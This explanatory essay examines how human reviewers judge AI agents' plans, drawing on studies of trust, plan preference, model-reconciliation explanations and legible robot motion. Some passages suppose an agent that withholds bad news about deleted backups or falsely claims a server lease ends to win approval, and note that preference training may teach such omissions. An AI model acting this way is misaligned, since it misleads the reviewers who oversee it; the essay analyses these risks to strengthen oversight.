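The paper calls trust calibrated if someone trusts a perfect plan or distrusts an imperfect one. Participants' trust was calibrated about half the time in every group, whether or not they could edit the plans. Calibration was much better for good plans than for bad ones, as expected when people trust nearly every plan. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was only 0.06.

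He et al. think the plans misled people because they were plausible. The plans were neatly numbered, followed a logical order and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". Seeing the plans carried out helped somewhat. In the fully automatic group, 89% had trusted the currency plan, and 52% still trusted the outcome after the assistant had made only one of the two trades.

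Plausibility is a likely explanation, but the study did not test it by comparing polished and clumsy versions of the same plan. Some of the trust was also more justified than the scores suggest. The card plan left out a step to look up the full card number, yet 78% of its fully automatic runs counted as correct. GPT-3.5-turbo is also weak by 2026 standards, so newer assistants should write fewer bad plans.

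Being involved in planning made participants less confident in the plans, and they reported more mental effort. But they did not become better at telling which plans to doubt.

### Three faults in three words

Suppose the agent writes its database plan as a paragraph:

> Pause writes so that no order goes missing, and confirm the pause with a test write. Copy every table to the new server, compare the two copies record by record, and report any mismatch before continuing. Point the application to the new server and place a test order to confirm that customers can buy. Delete old copy.

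In the last sentence, "old copy" is ambiguous, like "the old one" in the tests by Ji and colleagues. It could mean the data on the old server, last night's backup or, if the agent had to copy everything twice, the failed first attempt on the new server.

The plan also doesn't mention that the company's provider might delete a server's automatic backups along with the server.

Finally, the plan emphasizes the steps least likely to hurt the company. The first four steps take up 54 words and the deletion takes up three. Even if the agent named the right copy and mentioned the backups, a reader would still think mostly about the test writes and careful comparisons.

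A careful reader can detect selective emphasis from the text alone. She can reread the plan looking only for irreversible steps, and consider each one carefully however little the plan emphasizes it. She needs to know that deletion is permanent, but doesn't need to know anything about this company's servers.

She can often detect ambiguity as well, by asking what else each noun might refer to. But this works only if she can think of a second candidate, and someone who has never heard of the failed first attempt may know of only one old copy. A better test is to have two people separately write down which server and folder the phrase means. If their answers differ, the plan needs a name such as "db-old" instead of the description.

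She can't detect the omission, because the plan would read the same if the provider kept the backups. She can ask whether anything else will disappear, but the answer has to come from outside the text, for example from the provider's documentation. The currency plan has the same problem. Any person would have understood it as two trades, but it failed because of a rule that was in the tutorial and not in the plan.

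### When silence counts as bad news

A reader who can't see an omission could still protect herself by assuming the worst about whatever the plan does not mention. The economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that such scepticism leads sellers to disclose everything they know about the quality of their goods. Their argument applies to sellers who may keep quiet but cannot lie, for instance because buyers can check any claim.

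In the database example, suppose the deletion will destroy 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 backups, each equally likely. The agent knows the number, and its training has made it favour whatever gets a plan approved, so it does best when the reviewer expects few backups to be lost. It can state the true number or leave it out.

1. If agents never stated the number, the reviewer would expect the average, 2. An agent that knew the number to be 0 or 1 would do better to state it.
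2. Silence would then mean 2, 3 or 4, with an average of 3, so an agent with a 2 would state it as well.
3. Silence would then mean 3 or 4, with an average of 3.5, so an agent with a 3 would state it.
4. Only 4 is left, and silence gives it away.

Economists call this unravelling. The reviewer learns the number every time without having to ask for it.

But she has to be sure the agent knows the number. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. He answered that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

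Suppose the agent has looked up the backups only half the time. There are now ten equally likely cases. In five, the agent has looked and found 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 backups. In the other five, the numbers are the same, but the agent hasn't looked and so has no number to state. If an agent that has looked states 0, 1 or 2 but leaves out 3 or 4, the agent is silent in seven of the ten cases. Those seven cases contain 10 + 7 = 17 backups, an average of about 2.4. An agent that found two backups therefore still does better by stating the number, while one that found three does better by staying silent, so the unravelling stops there. The reviewer's estimate is right on average, but when the deletion is about to destroy all four backups, she expects to lose two or three.

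Reviewers of AI plans are usually in this position, because they don't know what the agent looked up before it wrote the plan. Unravelling also stops if disclosure has a drawback. Each extra line in a plan takes up the reader's attention, so an omission may only mean that the agent treated the matter as too minor to mention.

The company can partly fix this by requiring a line about backups in every plan that deletes something. The agent must then write the number of backups it found or "not checked", and a program can compare this with the log of the agent's queries. The reviewer can then tell whether the agent checked, and send it to check if it hasn't. This works only for subjects that somebody thought to include on the form. It also doesn't catch a false number that nobody checks, and deliberately false explanations are a separate problem.

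### Readers who trust silence too much

Even when the agent certainly knows, unravelling depends on the reader being sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender with private information decided whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

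The senders took advantage of this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. In the backup example, a reviewer might keep expecting a loss of 2 whenever the plan omits the number, even though the agent always knows it. The agent would then omit the number when it is 3 or 4, and the reviewer would underestimate the loss by an average of 1.5 backups in those cases.

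The exception for repeated feedback gives little reassurance to someone who approves plans. Most omissions do no harm, so she mainly learns from experience that omissions are safe. If a plan does remove the backups, the company will find out only when it needs one, perhaps a year later, when few people will remember what the plan left out.

A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. A company could similarly help its reviewers by having a program add a line such as "This plan deletes a server and does not mention backups," so that they don't have to notice the gap themselves.

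### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Readers could compare two plans and choose the better one instead of looking for faults. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people make this choice, using an interface called Planorama. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions. In total, 126 people made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

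Participants first chose which of two plans they thought would help them more. The program then gave them one of the plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes to find the answer, with a calculator for the mathematics and a search tool for the trivia.

To compare the plans fairly, the researchers had to allow for the fact that some participants were simply better at such questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

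P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the participant's skill, β is the question's difficulty when answered with a particular plan, and γ determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between skill and difficulty. If γ is 1 and a participant's skill is 0, a plan that puts the difficulty at 0 gives her a 50% chance, and a more helpful plan that lowers it to −1 gives her 73%. The full model also accounts for how quickly people reached correct answers.

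Balepur and colleagues then checked how often various ways of choosing between two plans picked the more helpful one:

| Basis for the choice | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most participants preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o preferred as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plans that six reward models preferred | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

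Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people's preferences were almost useless as a guide. Participants also did not do noticeably better when they happened to get the plan they had chosen, which suggests that the problem is not just a difference in taste.

The figures probably understate how well people can judge plans. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the label "more helpful" is uncertain, and errors in it push every row of the table towards 50%. In many pairs, the two plans may also have been nearly equal. Still, a reader who could reliably recognise a good plan should have done better.

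Participants tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, and in trivia they liked plans that repeated words from the question. The researchers read all 129 cases in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One involved a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works. The preferred plan was to find his "biggest box office hit", and several people typed this into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which did not help them. The other plan used the phrase "major films", and everyone who followed it answered correctly.

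In another case, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots in each, and the question is how many three-point shots she averages per game. Most people preferred a plan that works with the season's totals and divides by 15 at the end. The other plan divides first, which keeps the remaining numbers small (345 ÷ 15 = 23, then 23 − 4 − 10 = 9, then 9 ÷ 3 = 3). Both plans are correct, but 30% of the people who used the popular plan got the right answer, compared with everyone who used the other.

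In a sample of 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most failures happened when a person or an agent carried out a correct step badly. A reviewer looking for wrong steps in these plans would have found few.

### Training models on what people prefer

Developers train many language models partly on comparisons like these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people choose plans that look good, this training will produce plans that look better but don't necessarily work better.

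For the database move, raters might prefer a short plan that repeats "without losing data" from the request to a longer one that includes a line about backups. A model trained on their choices could learn to leave that line out. The senders in the laboratory game withheld bad news because they had thought about how the receiver would act, but training could lead to the same omission without any such reasoning, because raters kept choosing shorter plans.

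Balepur and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' choices, so this remains a prediction. Their participants also followed the plans themselves, whereas a reviewer only decides whether an agent may follow one. But participants and reviewers both have to work out from a text what will happen when someone acts on it, and Planorama gives little reason to think that people do this well.

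The results for agents are more worrying. The six reward models correctly predicted which of two plans would work better for the GPT-4o agent only 35% to 43% of the time. This is worse than chance, so a developer using them to select plans for this agent would have done better to pick the plan with the lower score.

The researchers recommend training on what happens when people use a response, as well as on which response they prefer. This is more expensive (their study cost $4,000), but for database plans a company could do much of it on test servers. Raters could read a plan and predict which data will still exist afterwards, and the agent could then carry it out on a copy. A plan would score high only if it worked and its raters had predicted the result correctly. Leaving out the backups would lower a plan's score, provided that the test servers had backups and somebody checked whether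 they were still there.

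## Explaining a plan to someone who sees the task differently

A person can understand every word of a plan and still misjudge it because she is mistaken about how the servers work. Suppose the reviewer of the database move thinks an agent can copy a database while customers are using it. Step 1, which stops writes, would then seem to halt orders for an hour for no reason, and she may remove it. Clearer wording wouldn't help, because it wouldn't correct her belief about copying.

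In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to work out which facts someone who sees the task differently needs. Earlier planning programs had mostly explained their plans using their own models of the task, an approach the paper calls a soliloquy. Model reconciliation also takes account of what the listener believes.

### One plan, two models

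The method treats the reviewer's beliefs as a second domain model, R, with its own preconditions and effects, alongside the planner's model, P. Each plan has a cost in each model, such as its number of steps, and the cost is infinite if the plan doesn't work in that model. C(plan, R) is the plan's cost in R, and C*(R) is the lowest cost of any plan in R.

A plan needs explaining when it is the cheapest in the planner's model but not in the reviewer's:

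C(plan, P) = C*(P), but C(plan, R) > C*(R)

An explanation E is a set of changes to R, all of which agree with P. It is complete if the plan is also the cheapest in the changed model:

C(plan, R + E) = C*(R + E)

In the database example, suppose the company has added deleting the old copy to the goal, so the move needs all five steps. In the reviewer's model, neither copying nor checking has the precondition that writes are off. Her shortest plan is therefore to copy, check, switch and delete, which takes four steps, while the agent's plan takes five. If she learns that copying requires writes to be off, no plan shorter than five steps works in her model. The agent's plan is then as short as any other, so this one precondition is a complete explanation.

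Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. Someone who doesn't know this thinks that action is unnecessary, but if she leaves it out of the plan, the robot may fall over.

A complete explanation shows that no better plan exists, which is more than some reviewers need. In *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020) separate explaining that a plan works from explaining that it is the best one. The sales manager may only want to know that the five steps will work, even if an engineer could think of a quicker way.

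### Four kinds of explanation

Real disagreements usually involve more than one fact. Suppose that, in the domain file, copying the database also copies the employees' user accounts, and the application can't switch until those accounts are on the new server. A separate action copies accounts, but the agent doesn't need it. The reviewer knows about that action but not the other two facts. She also doesn't know that writes must be off to enlarge a server's disk, but that fact is irrelevant to the move.

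Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation, which would include these facts:

| Missing from the reviewer's model | Plan patch | Model patch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying requires writes to be off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking requires writes to be off | Yes | Yes | | |
| Copying also copies the accounts | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Switching requires the accounts | Yes | Yes | | |
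| Enlarging a disk requires writes to be off | | Yes | | |

A **plan patch explanation** gives every difference that concerns an action in the plan. It is easy to compute but can leave out a difference that matters to the reviewer. She might also believe that a cloning tool could copy and check the database in one step, when the tool can't handle a database this large. The explanation would leave out this limit because the plan doesn't use the tool, so she would still think her way was better.

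A **model patch explanation** gives every difference between the two models. It is always complete, but it may be very long.

A **minimally complete explanation** is the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in the reviewer's model. There can be more than one. If plans are judged by their number of steps, telling her that checking requires writes to be off would work just as well, since the agent would still have to stop writes at some point. But she might then ask why the agent doesn't stop them after the copy, so two explanations of equal length may not be equally useful.

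A **minimally monotonic explanation** is the smallest one that stays complete whatever else the reviewer later learns from the planner's model. The minimally complete explanation in the table doesn't have this property. If a colleague mentions that switching requires the accounts, the reviewer will think the agent has forgotten to copy them. The agent can prevent this by telling her at the start that copying the database includes the accounts. A monotonic explanation is therefore better for someone who will review many of the agent's plans.

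### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program starts with the reviewer's model and tries changing one fact at a time, then two, and so on. After each change it computes the best plan in the new model, and it stops when the agent's plan is equally good. The example needs only one change, but with five differences there are up to 2⁵ = 32 models to consider.

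To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the program starts from the planner's model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. It can leave out the requirement for the accounts, but not the fact that copying includes them, because without that fact the plan would seem to lack a step. If leaving out one set of facts makes the plan fail, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In four test problems with ten differences each, this reduced the 1,024 possible models to between 32 and 128.

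The explanations can be much shorter than the full list of differences. In a block-stacking test domain, the models differed in ten facts, but the minimally complete explanations contained two or three and the monotonic ones three to five. In a delivery domain, the explanations were little or no shorter than the full list, since they needed four or five of the five differences.

The search can be slow because it has to solve a planning problem for every model it tries. On one block-stacking problem, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a shortcut that doesn't compute the lowest-cost plan. It has three requirements: the plan must work, either it must cost less than before or the reviewer's own plan must have failed, and every action must supply a fact that a later action or the goal needs. On two delivery problems,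 the shortcut took about 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100, but it produced three facts where a complete explanation needed five.

The planner could also avoid explaining anything by choosing a plan the reviewer already expects, called an explicable plan. This isn't possible for the database, because the agent can't copy it safely while writes are enabled. A later experiment showed that even where an explicable plan is possible, it may take a lot of resources.

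### How people gave and used these explanations

In an experimental follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in a simulated search of a damaged building. The robot inside had an up-to-date map, while the human commander outside had one from before the disaster, which did not show the rubble now blocking some corridors.

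In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 routes each by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve students only had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce such explanations without knowing the theory, but they may not unless asked to be brief.

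Many participants thought changes to the map were necessary but not enough, and some added notes comparing the cost of the route with that of an alternative. Some explanations also left out facts that the commander could work out by watching. If the robot has gone down a corridor, for instance, the commander can infer that the corridor isn't blocked. A reviewer who reads a plan beforehand can't make such inferences, so she needs more explanation than someone who reads the log.

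In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a route from the robot and judged whether the route was the best one or merely workable. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Passing didn't change their score. Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

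This evidence is weaker than it looks. Whenever the robot gave a complete explanation, the correct answer was that its route was the best, so participants could have done well by simply believing it. On a few maps, however, a plan patch showed only that the route would work, and participants tended to recognise this too, which suggests that they were reasoning about the map. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but because every explanation was true and every route was possible, the experiment couldn't show whether they would have noticed a bad plan.

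The experiment also measured what it costs to avoid explanations:

| Type of plan | Average cost to the robot | Facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Expected by the commander | 16 | 0 |

Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map. The theory assumes that a person can always find the best plan in her model, but people often can't find it or aren't sure they have. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, say that researchers are still far from an accurate model of human reasoning ability. In the meantime, they suggest simplifying the problem or letting the person ask about the alternative she has in mind.

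### Why this plan rather than that one?

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, built their method around such questions. They first showed 15 people plans for three different scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", 6 with "what" and 5 with "how". Most asked, at least implicitly, why the plan did one thing rather than another. With the types that concern timing combined, they were:

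| Question about the plan | Times asked | Example for the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Why use this action at all? | 75 | Why delete the old copy? |
| Why this action here and not another? | 35 | Why copy now, rather than test the new server? |
| Why not use this action? | 17 | Why not make a backup? |
| Why at this time? | 14 | Why switch at midnight, rather than after two? |
| Why in this order? | 10 | Why stop writes before the copy, rather than after it? |
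| Other questions | 17 | |

Krarup and colleagues studied people who knew the planner's model well. In an earlier drilling project they describe, users first asked general questions about how the model worked, and asked about particular actions only once they trusted it. A sales manager seeing her first database plan might also start by asking, "What does 'stop writes' mean?"

To answer a contrastive question, the system goes through four stages:

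1. The user asks why the plan does A rather than B.
2. The system turns B into a constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the domain model.
4. The planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the two plans.

Suppose the company has bought a tool that can copy a database in use. The copy takes 100 minutes, and the agent then has to stop writes and spend 10 minutes transferring the changes that customers made in the meantime. The planner has been minimising the total time, so it still proposes the original five steps. The sales manager asks why it stops writes before the copy, rather than after it. The system can express her alternative by adding data-on-new to the preconditions of stop-writes, so that writes can't stop until there is a copy on the new server. The planner then finds a different plan:

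| | Original plan | Plan with her constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 40 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Stop writes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Transfer later changes | Not needed | 10 minutes |
| Check | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Switch | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Delete | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Total time** | **65 minutes** | **135 minutes** |
| **Time without writes** | **60 minutes** | **30 minutes** |

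Her plan takes more than twice as long but halves the interruption. If a minute without writes costs the company *w* times as much as a minute of the agent's work, the original plan costs 65 + 60*w* and hers costs 135 + 30*w*. Hers is cheaper if *w* is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, which it probably is for a shop that loses orders every minute of the interruption.

Here the question reveals a difference in preferences rather than a mistake about servers. Krarup and colleagues focus on such differences and assume that the user and the planner largely agree on how actions work. They see the process as a negotiation in which the user can keep adding constraints until she accepts a plan, and she may well decide that her own idea was better. This is an advantage over model reconciliation, which changes only the reviewer's mind.

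Sreedharan and colleagues point out, however, that one higher-cost example doesn't show that every plan of that kind is worse. One example is enough if the planner guarantees the lowest-cost plan under the constraint, but many planners stop at the first reasonable plan they find.

Sometimes the constraint leaves no plan at all. This would happen with the sales manager's question if the new copying tool didn't exist, and she wouldn't learn from the answer "no plan exists" that copying requires writes to be off. Model reconciliation would supply that fact, so the two methods work well together. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses both for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as the water level in a tank. In these systems, a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists, because no program can settle the question in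 every case. Sarwar therefore also looks for proof that no plan exists within given limits, and for facts that explain why.

Krarup and colleagues collected questions that show what people want to know, but not whether the answers help. They say that a second user study demonstrated the benefits of their system. Users also need to use the same names for actions and objects as the planner, which is a serious obstacle for someone who doesn't know that "check-copy" is an action.

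### When nobody knows what the reviewer believes

Model reconciliation has a more basic difficulty. The 2017 method assumes that the planner has the reviewer's model in PDDL, but nobody has a PDDL model of what the sales manager believes about databases. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys several responses to this difficulty.

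A planner can work with a set of possible models of the reviewer's understanding and look for an explanation that suits all of them. Suppose the reviewer doesn't know either that copying requires writes to be off or that copying includes the accounts, and the agent can't tell which fact she is missing. It can state both, though she will already know one of them. The same approach works for a group of reviewers with different backgrounds, but the explanation gets longer as the number of possible models grows.

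Another approach is to estimate the reviewer's model of the task from her question. If she asks, "Why not copy the database straight away?", she probably thinks that nothing has to happen first. This needs much less guesswork, but it depends on her asking. Asking her comprehension questions about the plan can provide similar information, since a wrong answer points to a fact she is missing.

The third reply does not use an explicit model of the reviewer. Researchers collect people's reactions and train a program to predict whether someone given certain facts will find a step understandable. The planner then searches for facts that the program predicts will make the step understandable. Nobody has to write down the reviewer's beliefs, but the method favours explanations that people find satisfying, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that these may not be true.

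Minimally complete and minimally monotonic explanations don't help when a reviewer's mistake makes a bad plan look good. Suppose she believes that the nightly backups will automatically follow the application to the new server. The five-step plan is already optimal in her model, so the minimally complete explanation is empty. In the planner's model, the switch may stop the backups, but the plan is still optimal if the goal doesn't include keeping them running, so the minimally monotonic explanation is empty too. A plan patch or a model patch would correct her, because both include every difference about the switch. The two shorter kinds of explanation help only when the plan doesn't already look best to her, which is a major weakness when she is deciding whether to approve it.

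### False explanations that pass the test

The 2017 method requires every change to the reviewer's model to agree with the planner's model. Without this rule, the same search can produce lies, because an explanation counts as complete if it makes the plan optimal in the reviewer's changed model, even if it does so by introducing a false belief.

Suppose the reviewer wants to keep the old copy for a week, but the agent plans to delete it tonight because it needs the disk for another job. The agent could falsely tell her that the company's lease on the old server ends tomorrow. If she believes this, she will think that waiting is impossible and that deleting the copy is sensible. The false explanation is a single claim, and she is likely to find it more convincing than the true one.

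Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, give the example of a rescuer in a damaged building who takes a long route because rubble blocks several passages. When a teammate asks why, the rescuer has to mention all of the rubble to answer honestly. The rescuer could give a shorter answer that explains the route just as well by falsely saying that one particular open door is blocked.

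In a survey, 147 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged this and similar situations. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a person, and the third imagined misleading a robot. Most answers favoured the white lie about the door, with about 60% in favour when the listener was a robot. That support disappeared if the teammate would later find out, unless the teammate was a robot. Across all the situations, people were sharply divided, with few in the middle.

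The wording probably encouraged approval, since participants rated a statement that the lie "achieves the purpose of the explanation more effectively". The scenario also involved an emergency with little time to communicate, so their approval is no reason to think that reviewers would accept being misled about a database. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) mentions a case without an emergency, in which a personal assistant tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily.

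Participants objected much less to a true explanation that the speaker had not used when making the plan. For example, only 15% objected to telling a human teammate that two parts of the building have no connection on the upper side. Such an explanation may be adequate for a reviewer who wants to know whether the plan works. It is less useful for predicting what the agent will do next, because the agent's actual reason may lead it to act differently than the explanation suggests.

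A company can guard against some false explanations by having the agent state its reasons as facts in the language of the domain file. A separate program can then check each reason against the planner's model. This would catch the invented lease if the model contained the real date.

However, an explanation can pass this check and still be false. Suppose the sales manager correctly believes that deleting the old copy will break the report job. The planner's model doesn't contain the report job, so the search would treat her belief as an extra fact that makes the plan look bad. Because the search can remove facts from her model as well as add them, it would recommend telling her that the deletion has no effect on the reports. The explanation would replace a true belief with a false one, even though nobody had lied. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the human rejecting an explanation and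 asking for a change to the planner's model instead. That option has to be easy to find in a review.

### Explanations of a language model's plans

These methods need a domain model on the planner's side too. A language-model agent usually doesn't have one that a program can compare with another model, because its knowledge of servers is in its parameters. If it writes a domain file before planning, as PDDLCoder does, a program can compare that file with an estimate of the reviewer's beliefs. The result would explain the plan in the file, but it wouldn't show whether the agent follows that plan.

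Contrastive questions are easier to adapt. The sales manager can ask for a second plan that keeps writes on during the copy, then compare the two. But the agent may not try hard to find a good alternative to its own proposal, and a poor one makes the original look better. The company could have another agent write the second plan without seeing the first, and time both plans on test servers.

A language model could also predict which steps the reviewer would find strange. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) includes a prompt in which a language model has to imagine watching a robot and say whether the robot behaves as expected. The robot has to hand a medical kit to a human commander using the shortest plan. In one version, the robot has a label that reads "Explicable Agent", but the observer can't read. The label shouldn't change the answer,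 because it gives this observer no information. If the model changes its answer anyway, it is reacting to a word in the prompt rather than working out what the observer believes. A company would need to compare such predictions with its own reviewers' answers before using them to decide what to leave out of an explanation.

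## Robot movements that reveal what the robot intends

People who work next to a robot often have no plan to read and no chance to ask for an explanation, so they have to work out what it is reaching for when its arm starts to move. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion, which lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the goal, from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

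A robot can move as expected without making its goal clear. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use handwriting to show the difference. People expect a friend's diary to be written in a scrawl that is hard to read, not in the careful letters that the friend would use for a stranger.

### Inferring the goal from part of a path

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. They assign each path ξ a cost, C[ξ]. For simple reaching movements, the cost is the squared speed summed along the path, so the lowest-cost path to any goal is a straight line at constant speed. A path's predictability score is exp(−C[ξ]), so the lowest-cost path is also the most predictable.

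Now suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, and the observer wonders which goal it is heading for. The model gives each goal G the probability

P(G | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) · [exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] · P(G)

Here V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from the start, S. P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if paths become exponentially less likely as their cost rises, and if the lowest-cost way to finish can approximate all the possible ways.

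In effect, the observer works out how much less efficient it is to reach each goal by way of the movement so far than to go there directly. The goals with a small difference are the likely ones.

The legibility score averages the probability of the robot's actual goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count more. It could be T − t, for example, where T is the movement's duration.

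In an example with invented path costs, a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two neighbouring cups. The lowest-cost path to either cup has a cost of 10, and the observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely to be the target. The robot can go straight to the right cup at a cost of 10 or swing out to the right first at a cost of 11.

| Path | Part completed | Extra cost if the goal is the right cup | Extra cost if it is the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
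|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | One quarter | 0 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Straight | Half | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Straight | Three quarters | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Curved | One quarter | 0.4 | 1.4 | 73% |
| Curved | Half | 0.8 | 2.8 | 88% |
| Curved | Three quarters | 1.0 | 4.0 | 95% |

A quarter of the way along the curved path, for instance, the right cup has a weight of e^(−0.4) = 0.67 and the left cup e^(−1.4) = 0.25, so the probability of the right cup is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.25), or 73%. Someone watching the straight path has to wait until it is three-quarters finished to be equally sure.

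With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three moments, the straight path has a legibility score of 0.58 and the curved one 0.82. But the curved path's predictability score is only e^(−11) / e^(−10) ≈ 0.37 times that of the straight one. An observer who already knew the robot was reaching for the right cup would wonder why it was taking a detour.

The best path depends on the surroundings. The closer together the cups are, the more the robot has to exaggerate its movement. If there are three cups in a row and the robot wants the middle one, a straight path is also the most legible, because bending either way would suggest one of the others. A legible path may pass closer to a nearby obstacle than anyone would expect, which could look careless.

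### What observers and co-workers made of it

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model by showing 432 Mechanical Turk participants videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reached for one of two nearby objects. Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

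On average, people rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to what they expected on a seven-point scale. The legible path scored higher on a measure that combined speed and correctness, with 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would score 2.5. Both differences are statistically significant but small, and the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in the answers.

The result for expectations also varied by character, and was clear for the dot. The paper counts the result for the person as a success too, but reports a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint. For HERB, people found the legible path at least as expected as the straight one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, all five gave different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it went straight, another thought it could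 move only one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object for support. Using the model requires knowing what each observer considers efficient, much as model reconciliation requires knowing what each reviewer believes.

Watching a video is also very different from working with a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant had to collect the ingredients for that colour, so guessing the cup early helped. Each participant worked with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything but may twist and turn on the way.

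The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. In the test order, where the remaining cups stood close together, legible motion reduced coordination time by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. When the cups stood far apart, the type of motion made no difference.

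Participants did not finish the whole order significantly sooner with legible motion. Some guessed the cup early but looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained. Still, 12 of the 18 participants preferred legible motion. Functional motion did worst by a wide margin, but the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible, so the comparison does not show how well such motion usually does.

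The participants' own accounts of what they had expected were unreliable. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and some misremembered the straight path as heading for the wrong cup at first. In a follow-up, 16 people compared videos without having to guess the goal, and about 70% of the time they chose the straight path as closer to what they expected. When a movement makes a task easier, people seem to believe later that they expected it. A company that asks reviewers afterwards whether a plan matched their expectations could get similarly distorted answers.

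### Too much exaggeration

The legibility score can keep rising as the robot's detour gets wider, a flaw that the small example doesn't show. Suppose an enormous swing to the right has an extra cost of 10 if the goal is the right cup and 15 if it is the left. The model then assigns a 99% probability to the right cup, because the two cups are the only goals it includes and the extra cost is lower for the right one. A person would probably think the robot was broken or going somewhere else.

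Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited the search to a "trust region", the set of paths that are still efficient enough for the model to apply. The robot looks for the most legible path whose cost is no more than a fixed limit:

C[ξ] ≤ β

In the cup example, setting β to 11 would allow the curved path but nothing costlier.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven paths for the simulated dot, from the straight one up to a path with β = 320, to find out where exaggeration stops helping. In 297 usable responses, people identified the goal better as β rose to 40, but no better after that. The drop the researchers had expected at the highest values didn't appear. Most people watching the most exaggerated path had either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, so the measure didn't capture any confusion in between.

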